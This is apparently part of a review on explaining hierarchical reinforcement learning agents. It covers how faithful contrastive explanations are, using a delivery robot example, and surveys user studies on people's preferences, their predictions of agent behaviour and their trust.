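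| Attribution to a score difference | What favours CHARGE over DELIVER? | The network, its input and a named foil | Signed scores over the input | Gives no consequences, and accepts foils that could not start |
| Shapley values for a probability | Why is CHARGE likelier here than usual? | The policy and the states it visits | Shares that add up to the change | Takes too long to compute exactly with many features |
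| Linear gate comparison | Which features made CHARGE outscore DELIVER? | The gate's weights and input | Exact contributions to the margin | Gives no purpose, and doesn't work for deep gates |
| Reward difference | Which expected rewards favour CHARGE? | A separate value for each kind of reward | Gains and losses by kind of reward | Relies on poor estimates for a foil the agent rarely chose |
| Simulated foil | What would have happened with DELIVER? | A simulator and the state at the time of choice | Outcomes of both runs | Shows a real consequence that had no effect on the choice |

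## Does the explanation describe how the choice was really made?

"The robot went to charge because it would have got stranded after delivering your parcel" contains two claims: that charging was the better choice, and that the selector chose CHARGE for that reason. We can confirm in a simulator that deliveries with a low battery usually end badly, but this doesn't show whether that danger influenced the selector.

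*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the choice. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, argue that a truthful explanation has to take the decision-maker's own computation into account. An unfaithful explanation may still satisfy the person waiting for the parcel, as long as charging was the better choice, but it could badly mislead an engineer who wants to know what the robot will do after someone moves the charger.

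### The same behaviour for different reasons

Two agents can make the same choice for different reasons. In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared two agents that plan sequences of subtasks to drive a taxi around a small grid. An agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a coupon, and at first gains 50 for delivering the passenger. The older agent, PEORL, always aims to deliver the passenger, while the newer one, SDRL, looks for the plan that earns the most reward.

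Lyu and colleagues lowered the fare by 5 points in each new task. In the first seven tasks, both agents, SDRL and PEORL, learned to collect the coupon and then deliver the passenger. In the eighth task the fare was only 15, and the best plan was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger behind. SDRL switched to this plan, but PEORL went on delivering the passenger. In the earlier tasks, the explanation "It delivered the passenger because the fare was worth the drive" would have justified either agent's behaviour, but it was the real reason only for SDRL's.

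### Selectors that don't compare values

If the delivery robot's selector always takes the option with the highest value, its value estimates are part of how it chooses. We can check this by editing one. In the low-battery state, DELIVER had a total value of 1, including −6 for the risk of a flat battery. If we change the −6 to 0, the total rises to 7, above CHARGE's 3.5, and the selector switches to DELIVER.

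A selector trained by *policy gradient* might not react to this edit at all. Training adjusts its probabilities $\mu(o \mid s)$ directly, without first learning what each option is worth. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard rule for primitive actions. Applied to options, it changes the selector's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

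$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla_\phi \log \mu(o \mid s)\, \big(G - V(s)\big) \,\big]$$

where $G$ is the return that the agent received after choosing option $o$. If the return was better than expected, the choice becomes more likely. The baseline $V(s)$ makes training less noisy, but it is a single number for the whole state, so it can't rank CHARGE against DELIVER. The finished selector doesn't need even that number.

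We could train option values for this robot afterwards and subtract them. The difference might be an accurate forecast, but the selector never used it. A faithful explanation would be that, during training, choosing CHARGE in states like this one tended to lead to better returns than the agent expected.

The robot may never have compared CHARGE with DELIVER, even during training. If the selector uses softmax, each update that favours CHARGE also lowers the score for DELIVER. If the robot happened to try CHARGE first in low-battery states and did well, DELIVER could have become very unlikely in those states before the robot had tried it once. The explanation "It charged because delivering would have been worse" might still be true, but the robot's experience would have provided no evidence for it.

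Training can also introduce reasons that are unrelated to the task, such as the load-balancing penalties in SMoSE.

Habit can affect the choice too. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move coloured blocks in the game Minecraft by calling on skills it had already learned. Its selector learns by policy gradient, but a "stochastic temporal grammar" then adjusts the probabilities. The grammar records which choices tended to follow which in successful episodes. In simplified form, the adjusted probabilities are

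$$\mu'(o \mid s, o_{\text{prev}}) \propto \mu(o \mid s)\, \rho(o \mid o_{\text{prev}})$$

where $o_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous choice and $\rho$ is the probability from the grammar.

Suppose the delivery robot worked this way and had just finished a delivery. Its network gives DELIVER a probability of 0.6 and CHARGE 0.4, but in past successes the robot usually charged after a delivery, so the grammar gives CHARGE 0.75 and DELIVER 0.25. Multiplying the two gives 0.30 for CHARGE and 0.15 for DELIVER, so the robot charges with probability two-thirds. A saliency map of the network would show which inputs favoured delivering, but the robot will probably charge because it has just made a delivery.

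### When the sub-policies can't carry an explanation

Even if we know exactly how the selector works, "it chose option 3" explains little unless option 3 is a recognisable behaviour, and learned options often aren't recognisable.

Option-critic's options tend to shrink during training, often to a single step. If CHARGE lasts for one step, choosing it may amount to choosing "move left", and explaining it as a choice to make the whole trip to the charger would overstate what the robot chose. The usual remedy is a penalty for switching options, but the penalty can itself be the reason for a choice, since the robot may stay at the charger only because its designer penalized switching. The results also depend heavily on the size of the penalty, according to Harutyunyan and colleagues, and Klissarov and colleagues consider finding more general solutions an open problem.

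The opposite failure is for the agent to use one option nearly all the time. In one example from Chunduru and Precup, ordinary option-critic used one option 88 per cent of the time and a second for the rest, and never used the other two. Averages can hide this problem. Averaged over ten training runs, each of the four options ran about a quarter of the time, because different options dominated in different runs. We therefore have to look at the particular agent to find out whether there is a real choice to explain.

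Options can also share the work while behaving almost identically. We can check for this by comparing their action probabilities in the same state:

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\, \pi_{o_1}(a \mid s) - \pi_{o_2}(a \mid s) \,\big|$$

$D$ is 0 if the two options behave identically in that state and 1 if they never take the same action. If $D$ stays close to 0 while the options run, choosing one over the other barely changes what the robot does, and the preference may come from noise in training.

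A training term that pushes options apart can prevent this, but the options may then differ because of that term, not because the task requires it. Chunduru and Precup used such a term for their attention masks. With eight options, the term sometimes spread the masks too thin, and some of the ten runs didn't finish learning in the time allowed.

Names that people give to options after training are another source of error. Chunduru and Precup found that the options learned by ordinary option-critic kept changing after the agent's performance had settled. In snapshots taken 100,000 frames apart, the same option ran in different parts of the grid. If we named an option CHARGE after watching a few runs, the name might not fit other states, or the same states after more training. It would be safer to define the name first, for example as "ends with the robot docked", then count how often the option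 meets that definition in different kinds of state.

### Sub-policies with a meaning from the start

Researchers originally developed hierarchical policies to improve performance, not to explain choices. The degenerate options above suggest that a hierarchy alone doesn't make a policy interpretable. The October 2026 version of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes hierarchical reinforcement learning as bringing "interpretability by default", though only 12 of the 20 works it lists on hierarchical policies focus on interpretability. Qing and colleagues also give hierarchical agents as an example of explainable design. To make sub-policies interpretable, some designs fix their meanings before training, using words, rules, positions or modes.

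In Shu and colleagues' system, people describe each task with a skill and an item, such as "get blue", and the higher level can call on an earlier skill only by issuing its description. The description is therefore part of the mechanism, and changing it makes the agent attempt a different task. Shu and colleagues trained agents to pick up a block that was alone in the room, then added other blocks as distractions. The hierarchical agent succeeded 94 per cent of the time and a flat agent 29 per cent.

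The main drawback is that people had to define 24 tasks and decide the order in which the agent learned them. The labels also don't cover everything the agent does. At each step it can choose a primitive action directly instead of issuing an instruction, and that action has no description. A label also doesn't guarantee the result it names. "Find" worked 99.5 per cent of the time in the small rooms used for training, but only 72 per cent of the time after Shu and colleagues removed the wall between them. So "It is finding the blue block" accurately reports the instruction but may be a poor prediction of what happens.

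For the game Montezuma's Revenge, Lyu and colleagues wrote rules describing how each subtask changes the situation, such as moving from a ladder to the key. A planner puts the subtasks in order, and a neural network learns to carry out each one. The agent reached the maximum of 400 points for the first room after about 1.5 million samples, while h-DQN still couldn't do so reliably after 2.5 million. Part of this advantage may come from subtasks that were easier to learn. The design required expert rules for six named locations and custom software to recognise them on the screen.

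The rules explain why a plan is possible, but not always why the agent preferred it. In the game, the agent reaches the key by way of the lower left ladder. Going straight to the key from the lower right ladder would have been a shorter plan, but the agent never learned to carry out that subtask. The planner dropped the direct route because a subtask that succeeds less than 90 per cent of the time gets a penalty of 100 points, compared with 10 for a reliable one. A faithful explanation would therefore say that the agent avoided the direct route because it was bad at that subtask.

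A language model can write some of the rules. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent for which ChatGPT listed what each of 55 skills requires and uses up. The researchers checked the list against a database of the game and corrected six mistakes. Suppose an uncorrected mistake had made the planner treat a furnace as necessary for making a bed. The explanation "It built a furnace because it needed one for the bed" would then be faithful to the planning but false about the game.

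Subgoals that people can see need less prior knowledge. In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) trained a simulated robot arm whose higher level picks an intermediate position for a cube, shown as a green dot. The arm learned the pushing task slightly more slowly than a flat agent that used the same technique for learning from missed goals, and the picking-up task slightly faster. However, a subgoal shows only what the higher level chose, and the robot may not reach it. In a harder test, a robot hand ran out of time before turning a cube to the intermediate position, though it still reached the final one.

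Beyret and colleagues also drew a heat map of how highly the arm's higher level valued each possible subgoal on the table. After training, the values were highest about halfway between the cube and its target. The heat map may not explain the choice of subgoal, because one network (the critic) estimates the values and another (the actor) proposes the subgoal. Training pushes the actor towards positions that the critic values highly, but doesn't guarantee that it picks the one with the highest value. The heat map is therefore a good explanation only if the proposed subgoal, marked by the green dot, is near the peak. The designers fixed the last subgoal as the final target, so there is no choice to explain at that point.

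The newest of these designs uses modes. In *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, Qin and Zhao (2026) trained a robot whose higher level outputs two numbers, one for safety and one for efficiency. Fuzzy rules, which can apply to a greater or lesser degree, turn these numbers into weights for five parts of the reward, including speed, turning and distance from obstacles. After the robot learned four navigation tasks in sequence, its success rates on them ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The system needed demonstrations to imitate, hand-written reward terms and a value estimator with 600 fuzzy rules, and Qin and Zhao acknowledge that it is complex.

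Their results also show why a robot's success is poor evidence that its modes are meaningful. In a narrow corridor, a robot that imitated the demonstrations throughout training did about as well as one that soon relied mostly on its own experience. But the imitating robot always favoured safety, while the other learned to favour efficiency, which suited the corridor better.

Qin and Zhao support the mode names by comparing them with what a person would expect. In one run, the safety number rose to 0.76 as the robot approached obstacles near its target. However, the reward weights affect the robot's actions only through training. When the robot drives, its lower level receives both the two mode numbers and a summary of the laser readings, so it could have learned to use the readings and ignore the modes. We could check by switching the mode from safety to efficiency while keeping the readings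 the same, and seeing whether the robot drives differently.

### Three ways to test an explanation

The tests below are proposals for hierarchical selectors. Researchers have used similar methods mostly on flat agents, or for purposes other than checking an explanation. Even comparisons between explanation methods appear in only 55 of the 238 works reviewed in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

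We can test an explanation by changing the feature it cites. Suppose the explanation is that the robot charged rather than delivered because its battery was at 12 per cent. We restore the state from which the selector chose, raise the battery to 80 per cent, and run the selector again. If the explanation is right, the selector should now pick DELIVER, or at least become much more likely to. If it picks RETURN TO DEPOT instead, the battery affected the choice, but the explanation left out something else that led the selector to choose CHARGE over DELIVER. Atrey and colleagues used this kind of intervention to test claims based on saliency maps.

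The selector may still choose CHARGE after we raise the battery level, even if the low battery was a real cause of the original choice. Suppose it charges whenever the battery is low *or* a cleaning trolley is in the corridor. If both are true, raising the battery level alone has no effect on the choice. We would have to remove the trolley as well.

If the explanation cites a consequence, we should change whatever makes that consequence likely. For "it would have got stranded", we could leave the battery at 12 per cent and put a second charger next to the recipient's door. A selector that takes the danger into account should then be more likely to choose delivery. If it still sends the robot to the old charger, it may have learned to react to the battery reading regardless of whether the robot would get stranded.

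**Forcing the foil** tests whether the predicted difference is accurate. If the robot loses 10 points when its battery goes flat, and we ignore discounting, its battery values of −1 for CHARGE and −6 for DELIVER imply a 10 per cent chance of running out of power if it charges and a 60 per cent chance if it delivers. In the earlier simulation, the robot ran out of power in 3 of 100 runs that began with CHARGE and 58 of 100 that began with DELIVER. The estimated difference of 5 points is close to the simulated difference of 5.5.

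This result supports the claim that charging was safer, but not that the selector chose it for safety. A selector that reacts only to the trolley would also pass the test. Conversely, a selector that did choose by its estimates could fail because those estimates are wrong. Shah and colleagues ran half of this test when they overrode their robot's gate, but they did so to check the experts rather than an explanation.

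**Predict choices in unseen states.** We write the explanation as a rule, such as "charge rather than deliver if the battery is below 30 per cent", apply it to states that we didn't use to produce it, and compare its predictions with the selector's choices. A program should apply the rule, so that the score doesn't depend on how well a person understands it. "Because the battery was low" is too vague for this test, since it doesn't give a threshold.

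The score should be compared with a baseline. If the selector charges in 160 of 200 test states and delivers in the other 40, always guessing CHARGE would be right 80 per cent of the time. A rule that scores 82 per cent adds very little to that, so it's better to report the accuracy for CHARGE and DELIVER separately.

A rule can also predict well for the wrong reason. If the battery is usually low when the trolley is in the corridor, a rule about the battery will predict the choice correctly in most states even if the selector is reacting to the trolley. The test should therefore include states with a low battery and no trolley in the corridor, and states with a full battery and a trolley in the corridor.

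## Do contrastive answers help people understand and predict the agent?

Suppose the delivery robot gives a faithful answer, that it went to charge rather than deliver because it would probably have got stranded. The person waiting for the parcel may prefer this answer to a longer one, may trust the robot more after reading it, and may be able to predict what the robot will do tomorrow with the battery at 40 per cent. Researchers have measured all three effects, and an explanation that does well on one measure often does badly on another.

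Showing that someone understands the agent takes a test with right and wrong answers, because a preference is only an opinion about the explanation. Higher trust is a benefit only if the agent is trustworthy. Most of the evidence comes from non-hierarchical agents, and the rest from hierarchies that were written by hand or not trained by reinforcement learning.

### What people say they prefer

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for their flat grid-world agent and asked which one better helped them understand its behaviour. Some explanations were about the next action and others about the whole policy. Some listed every consequence, while others compared the agent's choice with its second-best one. When asked what had guided their choices, people said they preferred explanations that addressed strategy and gave plenty of information.

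That result is mildly encouraging for hierarchical policies, since "I am going to charge" is closer to a strategy than "I am turning left". But van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next action in their grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. They don't report how often people chose a contrastive explanation over a complete one, and participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do.

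Sreedharan and colleagues asked students to compare two explanations of why a foil was worse than a flat agent's plan. For foils that failed, 19 out of 20 preferred an explanation that gave the missing precondition to a shorter one that only identified the failed action and the state. For foils whose cost was too high, 16 out of 20 preferred an explanation in terms of concepts to a list of the cost of each step. This is evidence that people want reasons as well as outcomes, but it doesn't show that they want contrasts, because both explanations were about a foil.

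### Working out what an agent wants

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could identify the priorities of three flat agents on a simulated motorway. The agents earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations per agent, then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized.

In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three types, each with a different agent. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements:

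| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31 | not tested |
| Clips of the chosen and second-best actions | 42 | 40 |
| Bars showing the expected reward of each kind | 45 | 48 |
| Clips and bars together | 64 | 63 |

In Septon and colleagues' short early report of this work, participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. Guessing among three answers would score about 33 per cent, so participants given only the summary did no better than guessing. Participants did significantly better with both clips and bars than with either alone.

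However, people who saw only bars saw them just for the chosen action, while those who saw both bars and clips also saw bars for the second-best action. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from comparing the two actions' bars, which a reward difference would allow without any clips.

People's opinions did not match their scores. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the clips first, although the clips led to the lowest scores. The combination was ranked last by 26 participants, and one called it "too confusing for me". In the first study, the group that saw only the summary was the most satisfied on average, but the differences were not significant.

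Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found a similar mismatch in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They analysed answers from 127 people about flat driving agents and from 159 people about flat Pacman agents. In both cases, reward bars significantly improved people's judgements of the agents' priorities, but people's satisfaction and confidence did not rise to match.

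The Pacman bars showed only the chosen action, so they helped without a foil. The researchers also warn that the task may have favored the bars. If the bars show that an agent expects most of its reward from changing lanes, a participant can identify that priority without learning when the agent will change lanes.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a study in which counterfactual explanations, shown as altered game screens, helped people understand the strategies of different agents but did not help them choose a suitable agent for a particular task. Participants were also dissatisfied with the explanations.

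### Predicting actions and solving the task

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested prediction directly in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* They recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The rest saw a position in a maze and a decision tree describing a player's policy, then predicted the player's next move.

A complete tree gave a move at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree gave one only where the player differed from another player, Alice, and was otherwise labelled "same as Alice". Participants had already memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked. Each person made four predictions with each kind of tree. Small trees had four or five end points and large ones nine or ten.

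| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. People also found the small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of any size for the same policies. So contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were about half the size.

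The policies were flat sets of random rules, not learned by an agent. The trees showed where two policies differed but not why, so the study is more relevant to "How does this robot behave differently from the old one?" than to "Why did it charge rather than deliver?" Because the tree stayed on the screen, the test measured how easily people could read an explanation, not what they remembered from it.

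Sreedharan and colleagues' second study had a much clearer result. Students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. Whenever they tried an impossible move, the game restarted and showed them either the missing precondition or a saliency map. The 23 students who saw preconditions took 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, while the 25 who saw maps took 134 seconds and 53 steps. The maps highlighted the switch but didn't show that it had to be on.

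Here the foil was always the move the player had just tried, so the explanation was very unlikely to address the wrong question. But the students were learning the rules of a game, and knowledge of rules is easier to test than an understanding of how an agent chooses.

### Winikoff's study of trust

Winikoff compared contrastive and full explanations of agents' choices. The agents were hierarchical, but a programmer wrote their goal-plan trees. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 whose answers to a short and a long set of questions about trust were inconsistent.

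Participants read about a pancake-making robot and then a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and a third got none. After each scenario, they said whether the system had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they answered the longer set of questions about trust. These were the median scores out of 5:

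| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones ($p = 0.009$ for the robot and $0.042$ for the drone), but neither differed significantly from no explanation. The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations when it compares them with no explanation, but they are lower than the medians for no explanation either way. In the table, two-thirds of the gap between contrastive and full explanations comes from full explanations scoring lower than no explanation. The main advantage of contrastive explanations may therefore have been that they harmed trust less than full ones did.

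At the end, all participants saw both explanations for every scenario and said which they preferred:

| Scenario | Preferred explanation | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (robot) | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 2 (robot) | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 3 (robot) | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 4 (drone) | Full | Lower with full than with none |
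| 5 (drone) | No significant preference | No significant difference |
| 6 (drone) | Opinion split | No significant difference |

In scenarios 3 and 4, people preferred the full explanation, but those who received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received no explanation. Choosing explanations by user preference would therefore have lowered confidence in these two scenarios.

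The evidence on understanding is weak. In Winikoff's study, people who got contrastive explanations rated their own understanding higher only in scenario 2, with $p = 0.041$. Six independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Winikoff found no significant difference in how people rated the quality of the explanations or their level of detail. He did not ask anyone to predict what the systems would do.

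Both systems behaved sensibly, so Winikoff can reasonably count higher trust as a benefit. But the study didn't include a faulty system, so we can't tell whether contrastive answers help people trust the right systems or just make any system sound more competent. For example, a robot that charges whenever it sees a cleaning trolley could say "I charged rather than delivered because the battery was low", and this false explanation could be just as reassuring as a true one.

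### Why do the results disagree?

One likely reason is that some foils were not what people had in mind. In scenario 3, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by throwing it. The explanation therefore left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, so it would not have helped someone who wondered why the robot was flipping it *now*. Winikoff suggests that this is why people preferred the full explanation.

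Narayanan and colleagues' participants knew the foil but had no reason to expect it. They had to recall and apply an arbitrary rule before they could use the explanation, which may have taken more effort than the shorter tree saved. Sreedharan and colleagues' players supplied the foil themselves. This pattern fits the idea that a foil helps when it is the questioner's own, but the studies differ in many other ways, and none of them varied only the foil.

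Differences in explanation length also make the comparison harder to interpret. Winikoff's contrastive explanations were designed to leave things out, so their advantage might have come from brevity alone. He speculates that long or complex explanations reduce trust. When Narayanan and colleagues compared trees of similar size, the contrastive ones had no advantage. But students in Sreedharan and colleagues' study chose the longer text when it told them why an action had failed, so people may not mind a longer explanation if it answers their question.

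The results also depend on what people use the explanation for. Winikoff cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. For the delivery robot, an answer that helps a manager decide who is to blame for a late parcel might not help the recipient predict the next delivery.

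### What does a hierarchy add for the reader?

A hierarchy lets a robot explain only its high-level choice, as in "I am charging because the battery is low," or also explain why it took a particular corridor. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama tested this choice of detail with people who imagined being trapped in an office building after an earthquake. A robot guided them out and explained why its plan differed from the route they expected. It could give a high-level reason, such as a power cut, or a more detailed one, such as a locked door.

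They recruited 68 people and used 54 responses. They compared their method with two others, one that spread the details over the course of the plan and one that gave them in a carefully chosen order:

| Measure | Several levels | Spread over the plan | Ordered details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Actions that people questioned (3 of 36 were deliberately random) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
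| Average number of explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

People also reported the lowest mental demand with the hierarchical explanations. But they received fewer than half as many explanations, so we can't tell whether the hierarchy or having less to read made the difference. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it both as the accuracy of the plan and as how often the method's output matched people's responses. People questioned roughly the right number of actions, but the results don't show whether they questioned the right ones.

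The options in this study were groups of related facts that the robot could explain together. The study supports giving high-level reasons first, but it doesn't test contrastive answers about a selector because participants didn't ask why the robot had selected one option rather than another.

*State2Explanation* (2023) gives another reason to limit detail. In a study with 105 people, explanations for the game Lunar Lander improved people's scores only after two further steps of abstraction. The agent in that game acts so often that explaining every action would soon overwhelm people. Explaining a sub-policy once, when the selector chooses it, might avoid this problem.

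*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations from hierarchical and flat versions of a robot that takes part in group conversations. The hierarchical version decides in stages whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and what kind of remark to make, while the flat version makes all three choices at once. Both learned from recorded conversations rather than by reinforcement learning, and each choice lasts for one remark.

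Twenty people watched clips of the robot. When they saw both explanations side by side, they chose the hierarchical one in 45 of 80 cases and the flat one in 23. They accepted both in 7 cases and neither in 5. Satisfaction scores for the two types of explanation did not differ significantly, although the paper's abstract says people rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful.

Neither kind of explanation helped participants predict what the robot would do, even though they read an explanation of the choice they had to guess, with only the answer hidden. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several remarks were often plausible. Each person also made only two predictions with each kind of explanation, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The explanations gave the path to a choice without naming a foil, so they were not contrastive.

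### An experiment on sub-policy choices

There appears to be no published study that explains to people why a learned hierarchical policy chose one sub-policy rather than another, then tests whether they understood. The delivery robot could be used for one:

1. Train the robot in a simulator, and check by intervention that its explanations are faithful.
2. Show each participant a clip that stops just after the selector has made its choice. Ask what they had expected the robot to do. If they expected something else that was available, that is their foil. Otherwise, move on to another clip.
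3. Give one group no explanation and another a full one. Give a third group a contrastive answer about their own foil, and a fourth an answer about a different available foil. A fifth group gets a contrastive answer about a primitive action, such as why the robot turned left rather than right. Keep all the explanations about the same length.
4. Take the explanations away and ask about new situations. Which sub-policy will the robot choose? Will it still be charging when the battery reaches 70 per cent? Which way will it turn at the junction?
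5. Repeat the test with a faulty robot that charges whenever it sees the cleaning trolley. For both robots, ask whether the participant would give it an urgent parcel in a particular situation.

If the foil must be the person's own for an answer to help, the third group should predict sub-policies better than the fourth. If explaining the selector's choice helps, the third group should also predict sub-policies better than the fifth, though it may not better predict which way the robot will turn. The question about charging checks whether people understand that the robot may be committed to a sub-policy, which none of the existing studies tested.

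Parts of this design have precedents. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) describes a study in which people predicted a robot's next action and, separately, which goal it would reach. In a study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), 120 people first saw explanations and then, in a later phase, predicted what an agent playing StarCraft II would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction, which discourages guessing.

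The parcel question would measure whether people's trust is deserved. A good explanation should make people more willing to use the sound robot when it would succeed and less willing to use the faulty one when it would fail. If it raises trust in both robots equally, it reassures people without helping them judge which robot to rely on.

The experiment would need about 64 people in each group, or 320 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.
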